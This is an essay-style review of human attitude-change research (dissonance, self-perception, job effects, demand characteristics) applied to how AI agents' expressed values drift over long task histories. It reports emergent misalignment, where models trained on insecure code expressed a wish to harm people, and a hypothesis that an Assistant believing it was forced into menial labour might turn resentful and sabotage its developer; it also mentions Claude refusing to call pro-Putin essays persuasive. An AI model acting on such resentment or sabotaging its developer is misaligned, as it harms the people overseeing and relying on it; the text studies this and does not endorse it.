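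Kohn and Schooler (1982), in *Job Conditions and Personality*, applied a larger model of this kind and found effects in both directions. Self-directed work led to more flexible thinking and a more self-directed outlook, while oppressive conditions led to distress. In turn, flexible thinking and a self-directed outlook led over time to more responsible jobs with more independence. The job's effect was modest compared with the stability of the person. In a 1978 article on the same men, they had estimated that job complexity affected flexible thinking about a quarter as strongly as the man's own flexibility ten years earlier did.

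Schooler, Mulatu and Oates went back to the sample in 1994–95 and found that self-directed work still affected both thinking and outlook late in life (*Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers*, 2004). Some theorists had expected people's outlook to harden with age, and others had expected the effects of a job to accumulate.

The estimates depend on the assumption about the old job. If an unmeasured trait, such as ambition, put a man in a self-directed job in 1964 and also made his outlook more self-directed later, the trait's effect would be wrongly counted as the job's. A third wave of interviews and more complex models don't remove this possibility. Still, the results are hard to dismiss, because Kohn and Schooler found similar patterns among women and in other industrialised countries.

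Their explanation is "learning generalization". If a job rewards initiative and independent judgment, people learn to rely on them and carry the habit into the rest of life. Unlike the two theories in the previous section, this doesn't require a conflict between act and attitude or any inference from one's own behaviour, so it can change people who chose their job and like it.

### From the job to the ballot box

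Habits learned at work might also shape political opinions. Kitschelt and Rehm (2014), in *Occupations as Sites of Political Preference Formation*, argued that people apply the problem-solving they practise at work to questions about society. A nurse or teacher, whose work involves adjusting to other people's needs, should therefore become more tolerant of different ways of life than someone who operates a machine under close instruction. In European survey data, people who had more autonomy or worked mainly with other people held more libertarian views, which fits this argument. *The class basis of the cleavage between the New Left and the radical right* similarly argues that voters carry their experience of autonomy, control and routine into politics.

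A survey taken at one time can't show whether people's opinions or their jobs came first. Ares and van Ditmars (2024), in *A life course approach to political preference formation across social classes*, addressed this question with panel data, which follow the same people for years, and described it as unresolved. Kamphorst, Hooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Gender gap on the sociocultural cleavage*, argue that the subject people study can itself shape their political worldview, so a new social worker and a new engineer may already differ on their first day. Other panel evidence indicates that people choose occupations that suit their existing preferences, then adjust those preferences further in their first years at work.

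People also leave jobs that don't suit them. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, argued that people's choices about which jobs to take and leave make those in a workplace increasingly alike, which makes it hard to separate the person's influence from the setting's. A study that follows only those who stay will therefore overstate how closely people's outlooks match their jobs. Experimenters who assign tasks to a language model avoid this problem because the model can't choose which tasks to take or leave.

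Circumstances that change people's opinions may not change them all in the same direction. Cavaille and Neundorf (2016), in *Does Material Hardship Affect Political Preferences?*, argue that the effect depends on the political context. Someone who loses a job may blame the employer, the government, foreign competition or herself, and the explanation she hears most often probably affects what she concludes.

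### Unequal pay, rude managers and unexplained rejection

Theories of fairness at work give more definite predictions about bad treatment. J. Stacy Adams's equity theory, from the 1960s, holds that people compare what they get out of a job with what they put in, and compare that ratio with someone else's. A worker *A* feels underpaid relative to a colleague *B* when

$$\frac{O_A}{I_A} < \frac{O_B}{I_B}$$

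where *O* stands for outcomes such as pay and recognition, and *I* for inputs such as effort and skill. If two clerks produce the same reports and one earns $15 an hour while the other earns $20, the first should feel angry and try to restore the balance. She could ask for a raise, do less work or leave. She could also decide that her colleague is better qualified, or compare herself with someone else. Adams drew on dissonance theory here, and the theory inherits some of its looseness. Unequal pay should cause tension, but it may make one person resentful and lead another to justify the gap.

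Procedural-justice theories concern how decisions are made. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker showed in the 1970s that people often accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they had a chance to present their case. Later researchers added that people also react to how the person in charge treats them. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that respect matters because people take it as a sign that the group values them. On this account, a rude manager should weaken a worker's loyalty and willingness to follow rules even if the pay is good. Rejecting work without giving a reason denies the worker a chance to respond and evidence that the standard is fair, so it should make the authority seem less legitimate. These effects should be largest when the outcome is also bad.

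Jerald Greenberg (1990) tested several of these ideas in three factories of one company, which cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of them. At one, a senior manager explained the reasons at length and with evident regret. At the other, workers got a short, uninformative announcement. Theft rose at both, but more where the explanation was poor, and fell again after pay returned to normal. Field experiments on these conditions are rare, but this one compared only three factories, so a local difference could account for part of the result.

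Greenberg measured how workers acted towards their own employer, and fairness theories apply most directly to that relationship. They predict that badly treated workers will trust their manager or company less, but give little basis for predicting whether those workers will come to support unions or higher taxes on the rich. In his work on action and attitude change, Herbert Kelman held that major change is most likely when people act towards the object of the attitude. This suggests that attitudes towards a manager or company should change first, since a clerk deals with her manager every day but rarely with tax policy.

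Colleagues may influence whether a worker connects conditions at work with broader beliefs. *A social information processing approach to job attitudes and task design* (1978) argues that people describe their job attitudes partly from what they have done, much as in self-perception, and partly from what those around them think. If colleagues describe a pay cut as exploitation, they offer the worker a broader belief that explains it, but if they treat it as bad luck, she may never connect it with politics.

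### When people act as the situation suggests

A foreman who praises management in a survey may have changed his mind, or may be answering as he thinks a foreman should. Psychologists face a similar problem in the laboratory. Martin Orne (1962) called all the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter expects "demand characteristics". Participants who pick up on these cues may try to help by behaving as expected, often without intending to deceive.

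Orne found that people will keep doing pointless work for hours when it is part of an experiment. He gave participants a stack of 2,000 sheets, each with 224 sums, and told them to carry on until he returned. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. When he instructed people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one, they still went on for hours. Many assumed it was a test of endurance.

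In a 1964 experiment, Orne and Karl Scheibe showed that such cues can produce apparent psychological effects. Twenty men each spent four hours in an ordinary small room, without any sensory deprivation. Ten of them first gave a medical history, signed a release form and learned how to use a "panic button". The researchers told the other ten that they were a control group. The first ten showed more of the symptoms that people associate with sensory deprivation.

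Orne also proposed a check in which researchers describe the procedure to people who haven't taken part and ask them what would happen. If they can predict the result, the actual participants could have predicted it too and acted accordingly. Like Bem's observer studies, though, the check can't show why participants responded as they did.

### Did the Stanford guards change?

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Stanford prison experiment. In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. The guards humiliated the prisoners, several prisoners broke down, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study after six days. He concluded that the roles and the setting had made ordinary young men cruel.

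Banuazizi and Movahedi (1975) ran a check similar to Orne's. They described the experiment's set-up, but not its outcome, to 150 students from colleges around Boston. Of these, 81% worked out the hypothesis, and about 90% predicted that the guards would be hostile or oppressive. Banuazizi and Movahedi argued that the volunteers had arrived with a shared stereotype of prison guards and acted it out.

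That doesn't rule out a real effect, since people can correctly predict one. In the original report, Zimbardo's team noted that some guards treated prisoners worse when they were alone with them and away from the recording equipment. Guards who were only performing for the researchers should have been less harsh at those times.

Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) challenged the account with archive material and interviews with 15 former participants. He found that the researchers had given the guards rules and a daily schedule, many of them taken from an earlier student simulation, and had suggested how to make the prisoners feel powerless. The guards also had reason to think that they were assisting the researchers and that only the prisoners were being studied. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019) analysed a recording in which the student acting as warden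 urged a reluctant guard to be tougher for the sake of the study. The most notorious guard has said that he deliberately played a character modelled on one in the film *Cool Hand Luke*.

Zimbardo replied in 2018 that real guards also come under pressure to be firm, and that the guard in question had gone far beyond playing a part. The guards also invented some of the humiliations themselves. But if the researchers asked for toughness, the experiment can't show that the role alone produced it, which was the experiment's main claim. Selection may also have contributed. Carnahan and McFarland (2007) placed newspaper advertisements for volunteers with and without the words "of prison life", and found that people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism and lower on empathy.

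The experiment provides even weaker evidence about values. Nobody compared the guards' views on authority or punishment before and after the study. Even if Zimbardo was right about how a role can affect people, his evidence is about what they did during six days in that role.

### What a lasting change looks like

Kelman had already devised a way to distinguish shallow changes from deeper ones in an experiment published in 1958. Students at a Black college heard a recorded speaker argue that some such colleges should remain all-Black after desegregation. They gave their opinions immediately afterward, once under their own names and once anonymously, and again some time later in an unrelated setting. When the speaker had power over the college's funding, students agreed mainly when he would see their answers. An attractive speaker also influenced their anonymous answers, but the effect faded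 once students were no longer thinking about him. Only an expert speaker still influenced their answers to the last questionnaire.

Researchers can run similar tests outside the laboratory by studying people's roles. According to *The Role and the Person*, a role has merged with a person when she doesn't confine it to its proper setting, resists giving it up even for a better alternative, and acquires the attitudes that go with it. A judge who also acts like a judge at home meets the first condition. The foremen clearly acquired the attitudes of their role, but Lieberman's questionnaires were about the factory, so they provide little evidence of whether the men had changed elsewhere. Kohn and Schooler's results are better evidence of transfer, because they measured people's views on morality, trust and authority in general.

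It is harder to interpret how long the new attitudes lasted and why some reversed. Some of the foremen kept theirs for two years, but they were still foremen throughout, so this doesn't show whether the attitudes would have outlasted the job. The others may have reverted because they had only been pretending, or because returning to the shop floor changed their attitudes a second time. Kohn and Schooler's model implies that a second change is possible, since the current job has its own effect and a man who moves to routine work should gradually become less self-directed.

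A change that persists can be just as hard to interpret. Theodore Newcomb found in the 1930s that women at Bennington, a politically liberal college in Vermont, became more liberal during their studies. Most were still liberal when he traced them about 25 years later, but those who stayed liberal had tended to marry and befriend people who agreed with them, so their surroundings may have maintained the change. Whether a new attitude carries over to other settings is a better test than whether it lasts or reverses, because a foreman who expresses an attitude only for his employer's benefit has little reason to keep it up in an anonymous survey or a polling booth.

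## What would each theory predict for an agent with a long history?

Suppose an agent in the role of "Worker C" spends an afternoon summarising technical documents. Another program plays the manager and sends every draft back with the same sentence and no explanation. After the tenth rejection, someone asks the agent whether the system it works in is fair, and it answers differently than it would with an empty context. (The case is adapted from the simulated workplace of Imas and colleagues.)

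At least five theories could explain why an agent's expressed values drift over a long history. Two are dissonance and self-perception, applied to the agent's own actions. The third is that the history makes a certain kind of character more probable, such as a resentful worker, and the model answers as that character. The fourth is a simple context effect, in which words about rejection and rules make some answers more likely. The fifth is that the instructions at the top of the context lose influence as other text accumulates below them. Drift alone doesn't favour any of these theories, but they predict different things about what makes it larger or smaller, and sometimes about its direction.

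### Would thankless work improve an agent's opinion of the job?

Taken literally, both human theories predict that Worker C will come to think better of its job. It revised ten drafts without a reward or a stated reason. If it was free to stop, the revisions fit badly with the view that the work is pointless, and the easiest way to restore consistency is to decide that the manager's standard is reasonable. Aronson and Mills (1959) reported a similar effect in women who rated a dull discussion group more highly after an embarrassing initiation. Bem's reasoning gives the same prediction, because someone who watched a clerk redo a summary ten times for nothing would suppose that she cared about it.

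Fairness theories predict resentment instead, and so does the idea that the model adopts the character of a badly treated worker. The direction of the shift is therefore evidence about which theories fit, even if its size is hard to interpret.

Both human theories also predict a smaller shift if the agent receives a large reward or cannot refuse, although the 39-laboratory replication found no effect of choice in people. The theories differ on the role of the agent's initial view. Dissonance requires an existing view that the act contradicts, whereas in self-perception theory people infer their attitudes from their behaviour mainly when they have little other evidence. Dissonance theory therefore predicts a shift in an agent that was trained to reject hiding security flaws but has to write release notes defending it. Self-perception theory predicts that an agent with no consistent indentation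 preference will say it prefers tabs after using them all afternoon to indent code.

To compare the two, an experimenter needs a scale that treats firm and weak views alike. Log odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, do this better than percentages. On that scale, a fall from 98% to 95% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 72%.

### The model as Bem's observer

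Self-perception theory fits an agent's situation more closely than dissonance theory does. A student who had turned pegs for an hour could remember being bored, but a model has only its weights and the written record. (The software often stores intermediate results from earlier rounds, but the model computed them from the same text, so they add no information.) If the software discards the model's earlier reasoning and keeps only its actions, the model has to infer its reasons from those actions.

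A model could reproduce the dissonance pattern without any discomfort, as Bem's observers did. So even if an agent's attitudes shifted exactly as Festinger predicted, the shift would not be evidence that the agent had felt anything.

The parallel is imperfect because Bem's listeners initially knew nothing about the participant's opinions, whereas a model's trained attitudes affect its output in every round. Researchers can allow for this difference by predicting that a model will resist the inference on topics where training gave it a firm view, much as later observers did once they knew a participant's original attitude.

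In Bem's theory, the same person turns the pegs and rates the task, but it is harder to say whom an agent's transcript is about. When a transcript shows Worker C redoing a summary without complaint, the model may treat this as evidence about its own attitudes or about a character whose lines it is writing. Either inference could lead it to answer that the work is worthwhile. If it is writing a character, though, "What does Worker C think?" and "What do you think, now that the job is over?" should produce different answers.

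It is also unclear what "itself" would mean for an AI agent. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses whether a mind, if there is one, belongs to the model, to a single running instance or to the persona. The answer affects how much a transcript should count. The same weights would have produced quite different text from a different prompt, so one transcript is weak evidence about the model as a whole. For a single instance, the transcript is its entire history. For a persona that appears in millions of conversations, one transcript could justify a small revision but hardly a new outlook.

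### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that output in reply to that input. This explains emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests went on to express a wish to harm people. Someone who plants security holes unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable in other situations too. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader change disappeared, because the code then only showed that the Assistant follows instructions.

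Bem's observers discounted a lie told for $20 in much the same way, so the persona account should also predict a smaller shift when an agent acts under orders. This evidence comes from training, though, not from text in the context. The best evidence connecting the two comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Marks and colleagues cite. They found that training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all change a model's behaviour through the same internal representations of traits such as "evil" or sycophancy.

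Marks and colleagues describe something like Worker C's afternoon. They predict, but have not tested, that if the Assistant believes people forced it to do menial labour without its consent, the model may portray it as resentful, and a resentful Assistant might sabotage its developer. Imas and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results, that agents given grinding work take on the personas of people who do such work. One reader objected that this is persona adoption, not preference drift. It is both under the broad definition of drift used here, but the distinction affects how far we should expect the change to extend beyond the role.

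Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on the open question of how much of a model's behaviour comes from its persona. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. In between, a simple "router" might pick whichever persona keeps the user engaged, although no persona has that goal.

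One of their observations suggests that a trained model does more than simulate the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, with heads leading to a dice problem and tails to a plan to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two outcomes in such messages about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had influenced text written as the user, which makes it harder to treat them as confined to one role.

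Marks and colleagues also consider the possibility that a model may continue a whole story, not just a character. A history in which a loyal worker suffers one injustice after another could read like the start of a rebellion, while the same events in another order might not. Experimenters could test this by changing the order of the events.

The main criticism is that personas leave out much of what newer models do. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on whether the approach could keep a superintelligent AI safe, accepts the account as roughly true for now but calls it incomplete. Current models often reason at length before answering, and they propose several solutions, compare them and choose one. The essay argues that a persona can influence which solutions come up and which one wins, but that the search has nothing to do with personas. It adds that large-scale reinforcement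 learning, which rewards solutions that work, strengthens this search. One reader replied that the distinction between model and character matters less once a model's personality is stable. Marks and colleagues say they did not find the account a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition.

If the criticism is right, the persona account should work better for an agent's opinions about its manager than for its choice of database settings. The account is also hard to test in practice, because nobody has a list of personas and researchers can nearly always find one that fits after the fact. A fair test would name the persona beforehand and estimate how well it fits the history, for example by telling a copy of the model to play an aggrieved worker and computing the probability it assigns to the text of that history.

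### How ten exchanges could produce an aggrieved worker

Bayes' rule turns the persona account into numbers. If the history consists of events $e_1$ to $e_n$, then

$$P(\text{persona} \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\text{persona}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid \text{persona})$$

The first factor is the persona's probability before the task starts. Each other factor is the probability of one event in text featuring that persona.

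Suppose there are only two candidate personas, the default Assistant and an aggrieved worker, and that the worker starts with a probability of 2%. Text by resentful workers contains more unexplained rejections than text by contented assistants, so assume each exchange with the manager is 1.5 times as likely under the worker persona. The odds of the worker persona start at 2 to 98, or 0.0204, and each exchange multiplies them by 1.5. After six exchanges they are 0.0204 × 11.4 = 0.23, a probability of about 19%. After ten they are 0.0204 × 57.7 = 1.18, a probability of 54%.

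*R$^2$A* (2026) describes a model's behaviour as a mixture of its personas' behaviours, each weighted by that persona's probability in the current context. If the default persona answers 3 on a 7-point scale of dissatisfaction and the aggrieved worker answers 5, the expected answer after six exchanges is 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 5, or about 3.4. After ten exchanges, it is about 4.1.

The average would be 3.4, but about four runs in five should give a 3 and the rest a 5. If a single character's attitude changed gradually instead, most runs would move a little. Plotting the separate answers can therefore distinguish the two cases even when their averages are the same.

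### Why repeated rejections count for less

The calculation treats each exchange as independent evidence, which is wrong for Worker C. The correct factor for an event is its probability given the persona *and everything that has already happened*. Once a manager has sent the same sentence three times, a fourth rejection is likely whether the worker is resentful or content. The ratio of its probabilities under the two personas therefore falls from 1.5 towards 1, and the odds stop growing.

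The probability of the aggrieved worker depends heavily on how quickly this happens. In the table's middle column, the total evidence, measured in log odds, grows with the square root of the number of exchanges. In the last column, each exchange adds half as much evidence as the one before.

| Exchanges | Independent evidence | Square-root growth | Halving each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
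| 6 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 54% | 7% | 4% |
| 100 | over 99% | 54% | 4% |

With halving, the persona's probability never exceeds 4.4%, and the expected answer never exceeds 3.1. A hundred copies of one rejection would then shift the answer less than six varied signs of mistreatment would, because each varied sign adds new evidence. The persona account therefore predicts that the variety of a history matters more than its length.

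### Do models actually update like this?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that language models use Bayesian inference to pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. The paper argues that training documents are coherent over long stretches, so predicting the next word requires inferring what kind of document it is. On this account, a model given a prompt of examples infers the concept they share. Small networks trained on an artificial dataset with this structure did learn from examples in context.

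Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on personas. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether a statement is something the model would say and the Assistant answers as, for instance, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. They then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in character. Leaving out a second part of the study, in which they altered the model's internal activations directly, their equation is

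$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona} \mid \text{history})}{1 - P(\text{persona} \mid \text{history})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of exchanges, *b* the initial log odds, *γ* the strength of the evidence and *α* how quickly further examples lose value. With *α* at 0, every example counts in full. With *α* at 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of *N*, as in the middle column above.

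The equation gives an S-shaped curve, in which behaviour hardly changes at first, then changes quickly, then levels off near its maximum. The persona becomes more likely than not at $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, which for the aggrieved worker is about 10 exchanges if *α* is 0 and 92 if *α* is 0.5. An agent could therefore look stable for most of a job and then change within a few steps.

Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 in both Llama 3.1 8B and the 70B version, which took on the personas after only a few examples. But the predictions were for unseen strengths of the activation changes, at history lengths already in the data. They confirm the shape of the curve but don't show that a curve fitted to short histories can predict behavior after longer ones. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over 100 sequences in which every answer matched the persona,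 but Worker C's history is mostly summaries of technical documents, and few of its lines are relevant to any persona.

Stricter tests have gone against the Bayesian account. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' stated beliefs are consistent with one another and whether they reach the correct answer when there is one. They found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. This is compatible with the close fit above because Bigelow and colleagues estimated the correction *α* from the data. Under their assumptions, an ideal reasoner would have given every example full weight.

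A related test matters more for agents, which write much of their own history. Someone who reasons consistently cannot expect, on average, to be persuaded by her own next sentence. Say the aggrieved worker is at 20%, and would complain in 60% of its replies, against 40% for the default persona. The model then complains in 44% of runs. A complaint raises the persona to 27% and its absence lowers it to 14%, and the average over all runs is still exactly 20%. The model's own replies should spread the runs apart without shifting their average, so a systematic shift would have to come from text that the model did not write, such as the manager's rejections. (This assumes the software samples answers at the model's own probabilities. If it favours the likeliest replies, these will tend to reinforce whichever persona is ahead.)

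*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls this the martingale property. It reports that in 2024 Falck and colleagues found that language models violated the property on synthetic and toy tasks, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. If an agent's replies alone shift its average answer, then either the model updates inconsistently or something like self-perception is causing the shift.

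### Shifts that need no character

The simplest rival to these theories is a plain context effect, and evidence from real work suggests taking it seriously. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took long, donated coding sessions and asked models unrelated questions at points along the way, such as which programming language was their favourite. In a fresh chat, models usually say they have no preferences. After a real session, many named a language, far more often than after meaningless filler text of the same length. But shuffled sessions and sessions from somebody else's project had about as much effect, so the change came from working text in general and did not depend on a particular sequence of events. The change was also already present at the earliest point measured, which is hard to reconcile with slow accumulation of any kind. However, Ding and colleagues measured how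 the models talked about themselves, and being willing to name a favourite language does not amount to a change in values.

The fading of instructions should produce a slower change. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, produces each word by giving a weight to every part of the earlier text. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on new text leaves less for the old. If a model weighted everything equally, a 500-word instruction would have half the total in a 1,000-word context and 0.5% in a 100,000-word one. Real models don't weight everything equally, and their training teaches them to favour instructions, but some loss is plausible. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

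The content of a conversation also matters, so the fading of opening instructions cannot be the whole explanation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations and found that they moved well away from the default persona in conversations resembling therapy or about the philosophy of AI, but only slightly in coding and writing. These models had no system prompt, so they had no opening instructions to fade.

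Fading also implies that as an agent's instructions weaken, it should drift towards the answer it gives without any instructions, not towards a new opinion. If the uninstructed model is satisfied with its working conditions, fading can't explain an aggrieved Worker C.

### The predictions side by side

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) programmed several theories of human attitude change into simulated actors. They note that the theories often predict the same behaviour in the classic experiments. An agent's history offers more ways to tell the theories apart, because experimenters can edit it line by line.

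| | Dissonance | Self-perception | Persona inference | Plain context effect | Fading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model shown as author** | Larger shift | Larger shift | Somewhat larger shift | No difference | No difference |
| **Free to refuse** | Larger shift | Larger shift | Larger shift from its own acts | No difference | No difference |
| **Large reward** | Smaller shift | Smaller shift | More contented answers | Only through the wording | No difference |
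| **Strong initial view** | Needed for a conflict | Prevents the shift | Delays the shift | Reduces the shift | Trained views stay, instructed ones fade |
| **Longer history** | Grows only with new conflicts | Grows with new kinds of act | S-shaped, but flat if events repeat | Depends on how much text is relevant | Grows steadily |
| **Unrelated topics** | Little change | Little change | Change wherever the persona has a view | Change where words or themes overlap | Change wherever the instructions applied |
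| **Removing part of the history** | Removing an excuse increases the shift | Removing the agent's own acts ends it | Removing one of many repeats does little | Removing the relevant text ends it | Removing any long stretch reduces it |

Authorship separates the two human theories from the last two accounts, but it does less to isolate persona inference. Under persona inference, some of the effect should remain when the author changes, because a manager's rejection is evidence of an aggrieved worker even if Worker C never replies. A bitter reply is still stronger evidence if the Assistant wrote it. Transfer to unrelated topics is a more distinctive sign of persona inference. If ten rejected summaries also change an agent's views on inheritance tax, dissonance and self-perception don't easily explain the change, since the agent did nothing related to tax. Persona inference could explain it,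 because a character who resents employers might well have views on inheritance tax too.

Dissonance theory's riskiest prediction is about reward. Suppose Worker C has written a glowing review of its manager. One version of the record says it earned a large bonus for the review, and another says it earned a small payment. Dissonance and self-perception theories both predict a better opinion of the manager after the small payment. A persona built from ordinary writing about work should be happier with the bonus. But models have also been trained on many accounts of the $1 and $20 experiment, so a record that resembles it too closely may prompt the textbook result.

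Removing the entire history is the least informative test, because every theory predicts that the agent's values will return to their starting point. Experimenters can learn more by removing a single line. If they delete only the sentence about the bonus and keep the glowing review, dissonance theory makes the unusual prediction that the shorter record will produce a larger shift.

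## Do language models behave like people in the classic dissonance experiments?

The classic dissonance experiments involve a single act, such as writing an essay or telling a lie, so they are easier to run on a language model than a job of several hundred steps. In the best-known attempt, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin more favourably after writing an essay in his favour, and the shift was larger when the prompt offered the model a choice of sides. Psychologists had long reported the same pattern in people, but a replication across 39 laboratories found no effect of choice on people's attitudes.

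### Rating Putin after an essay

For *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues held 150 conversations with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website in October 2024. They began each by requesting an essay of about 600 words, supposedly as material for a future experiment. In 100 of the conversations, they told the model that it could freely choose whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. They requested more positive essays in half of these conversations and more negative ones in the other half. In the remaining 50, the control group, the model wrote about the normal distribution.

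In the next message, Lehr and colleagues told the model that it had an unrelated task, and that it should ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin. They asked it to rate from 1 to 7 how good a leader he is, how good he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been and how visionary he is. They put each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that the answers could not affect one another. They combined the four answers into one score, on which 0 is the average conversation and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The average score was 1.04 after positive essays, 0.00 after control essays and −1.03 after negative ones.

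Ratings after positive and control essays differed by a Cohen's *d* of 2.16, but this isn't comparable with human figures, because a model's answers vary little between runs, which inflates *d*. In one small pilot, *d* reached 18.8. The shift was also large in scale points. In an early pilot without the instruction to ignore the essay, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at 5.14 out of 7 after positive essays, 3.97 after control essays and 2.10 after negative ones. By comparison, arguing for higher fees moved the students in the 39-laboratory replication by about half a point on a longer scale.

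GPT-4o also started from a different position than the students, who firmly opposed higher fees. Its control rating in that pilot was almost exactly the midpoint, so neither essay conflicted with a firm opinion. Dissonance theory gives no strong reason to expect a shift in such a case, but self-perception theory and a simple context effect do. In another pilot, though, GPT-4o's control ratings of Putin's leadership style were clearly negative, at 2.5 to 2.9, and positive essays still raised its ratings above 5.

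### What did the offer of a choice add?

A plain context effect could explain the first study's result, since an essay full of praise might make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that such an effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice. They therefore ran a second study of 900 conversations, in which half the prompts offered a choice as before and half gave an order. The order for a positive essay ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They expected choice to make no difference. The average scores were as follows.

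| | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Scores were higher in the choice condition after positive essays (*d* = 0.98) and lower after negative ones (*d* = 0.25). Most of the difference between these effects disappears when each group is compared with its own control group. Scores were slightly higher with a choice even after the control essay, on the normal distribution, which increases the apparent effect for positive essays and reduces it for negative ones. Relative to the controls, choice increased the shift by 0.29 standard deviations in one direction and 0.27 in the other.

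The gap between the two kinds of essay was about three quarters as large when GPT-4o was following instructions as when it was given a choice. For agents, the shift under instructions matters more than the added effect of choice, because an agent in the middle of a job is nearly always following instructions.

One of the results depends on how the answers are coded. GPT-4o sometimes described Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale, but gave a rating of 3.5. Lehr and colleagues had not foreseen this when they registered their plan, and decided afterwards to average the two. With the numerical ratings alone, the direct comparison of chosen and ordered negative essays falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). The overall effect of choice is significant under every coding.

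### Were the chosen essays more persuasive?

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice and then been more influenced by them. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on how favourable the writer seemed to him, how positive and clear the essay was, and how satisfying it would be to someone who already agreed. They had wanted to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude refused to call any praise of Putin persuasive.

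The essays differed only slightly between conditions. Adjusting for all four essay ratings reduced the effect of choice on the gap from 0.56 to 0.53, so essay quality explains little of that effect. The negative essays are especially strong evidence of this, because those GPT-4o wrote when given a choice were slightly milder than those it wrote under orders, yet it gave lower ratings after writing them.

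The check depends on the quality of Claude's ratings, which clustered near the ends of the scales. Average clarity was around 6.9 out of 7 in every condition, which leaves almost no room for a difference to appear. A stricter method would be to paste the same essay into the record after each prompt, as if the model had written it in response. Any remaining difference would then have to come from the prompts.

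### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, doubted that GPT-4o's own authorship contributed to the shift. They repeated the first study three times, adding conditions in which the user supplied the essay. They ran one version on the ChatGPT website and another through OpenAI's programming interface. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text and labelled the essay as either the model's or the user's. In every condition of all three versions, ratings of Putin moved toward the essay's position.

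This is good evidence that an essay can influence a model that didn't write it, but authorship could still matter. If a user's essay moved the rating by one point and the model's own essay moved it by two, half of the larger shift would depend on authorship. Testing for this requires comparing the sizes of the two shifts, and the text of the comment includes no estimate of the difference.

Another problem with the comparison is that when a user pastes in an essay praising Putin, the model may take it as the user's own opinion and answer accordingly. Lehr and colleagues noticed in their pilots that GPT-4o rated Putin more highly after a user called him underrated. Pasted essays and the model's own essays could therefore have similar effects for different reasons, the first by suggesting what the user thinks and the second by suggesting what the Assistant thinks. An essay by a third party,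 such as a newspaper columnist whom the user neither praises nor criticises, would be a better comparison.

Cummins and colleagues also object that everything a model writes depends on its context, so a "context window" effect cannot be a rival to some other explanation. The label is misleading, but Lehr and colleagues used it to mean something narrower, that positive text makes later text more positive, and evidence could show that this is false. Cummins and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Chat models receive markers showing whose turn each passage belongs to. These markers are part of the context too, and developers train the models to treat the two kinds of text differently.

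In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny treating the model as a person. They had written that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and that this is not a sign of sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s comment. The comment's most vulnerable claim is that the shift in the model's ratings does not depend on who wrote the essay. That claim would be wrong if the model's own essays moved its ratings further than identical essays by someone else. Even then, authorship would not explain most of the original shift if other people's essays still had a large effect.

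### What would authorship and choice effects show?

An authorship effect alone would show that a model gives more weight to text in its own turns. Dissonance, self-perception and persona inference all predict this, so the effect would not support one explanation over the others.

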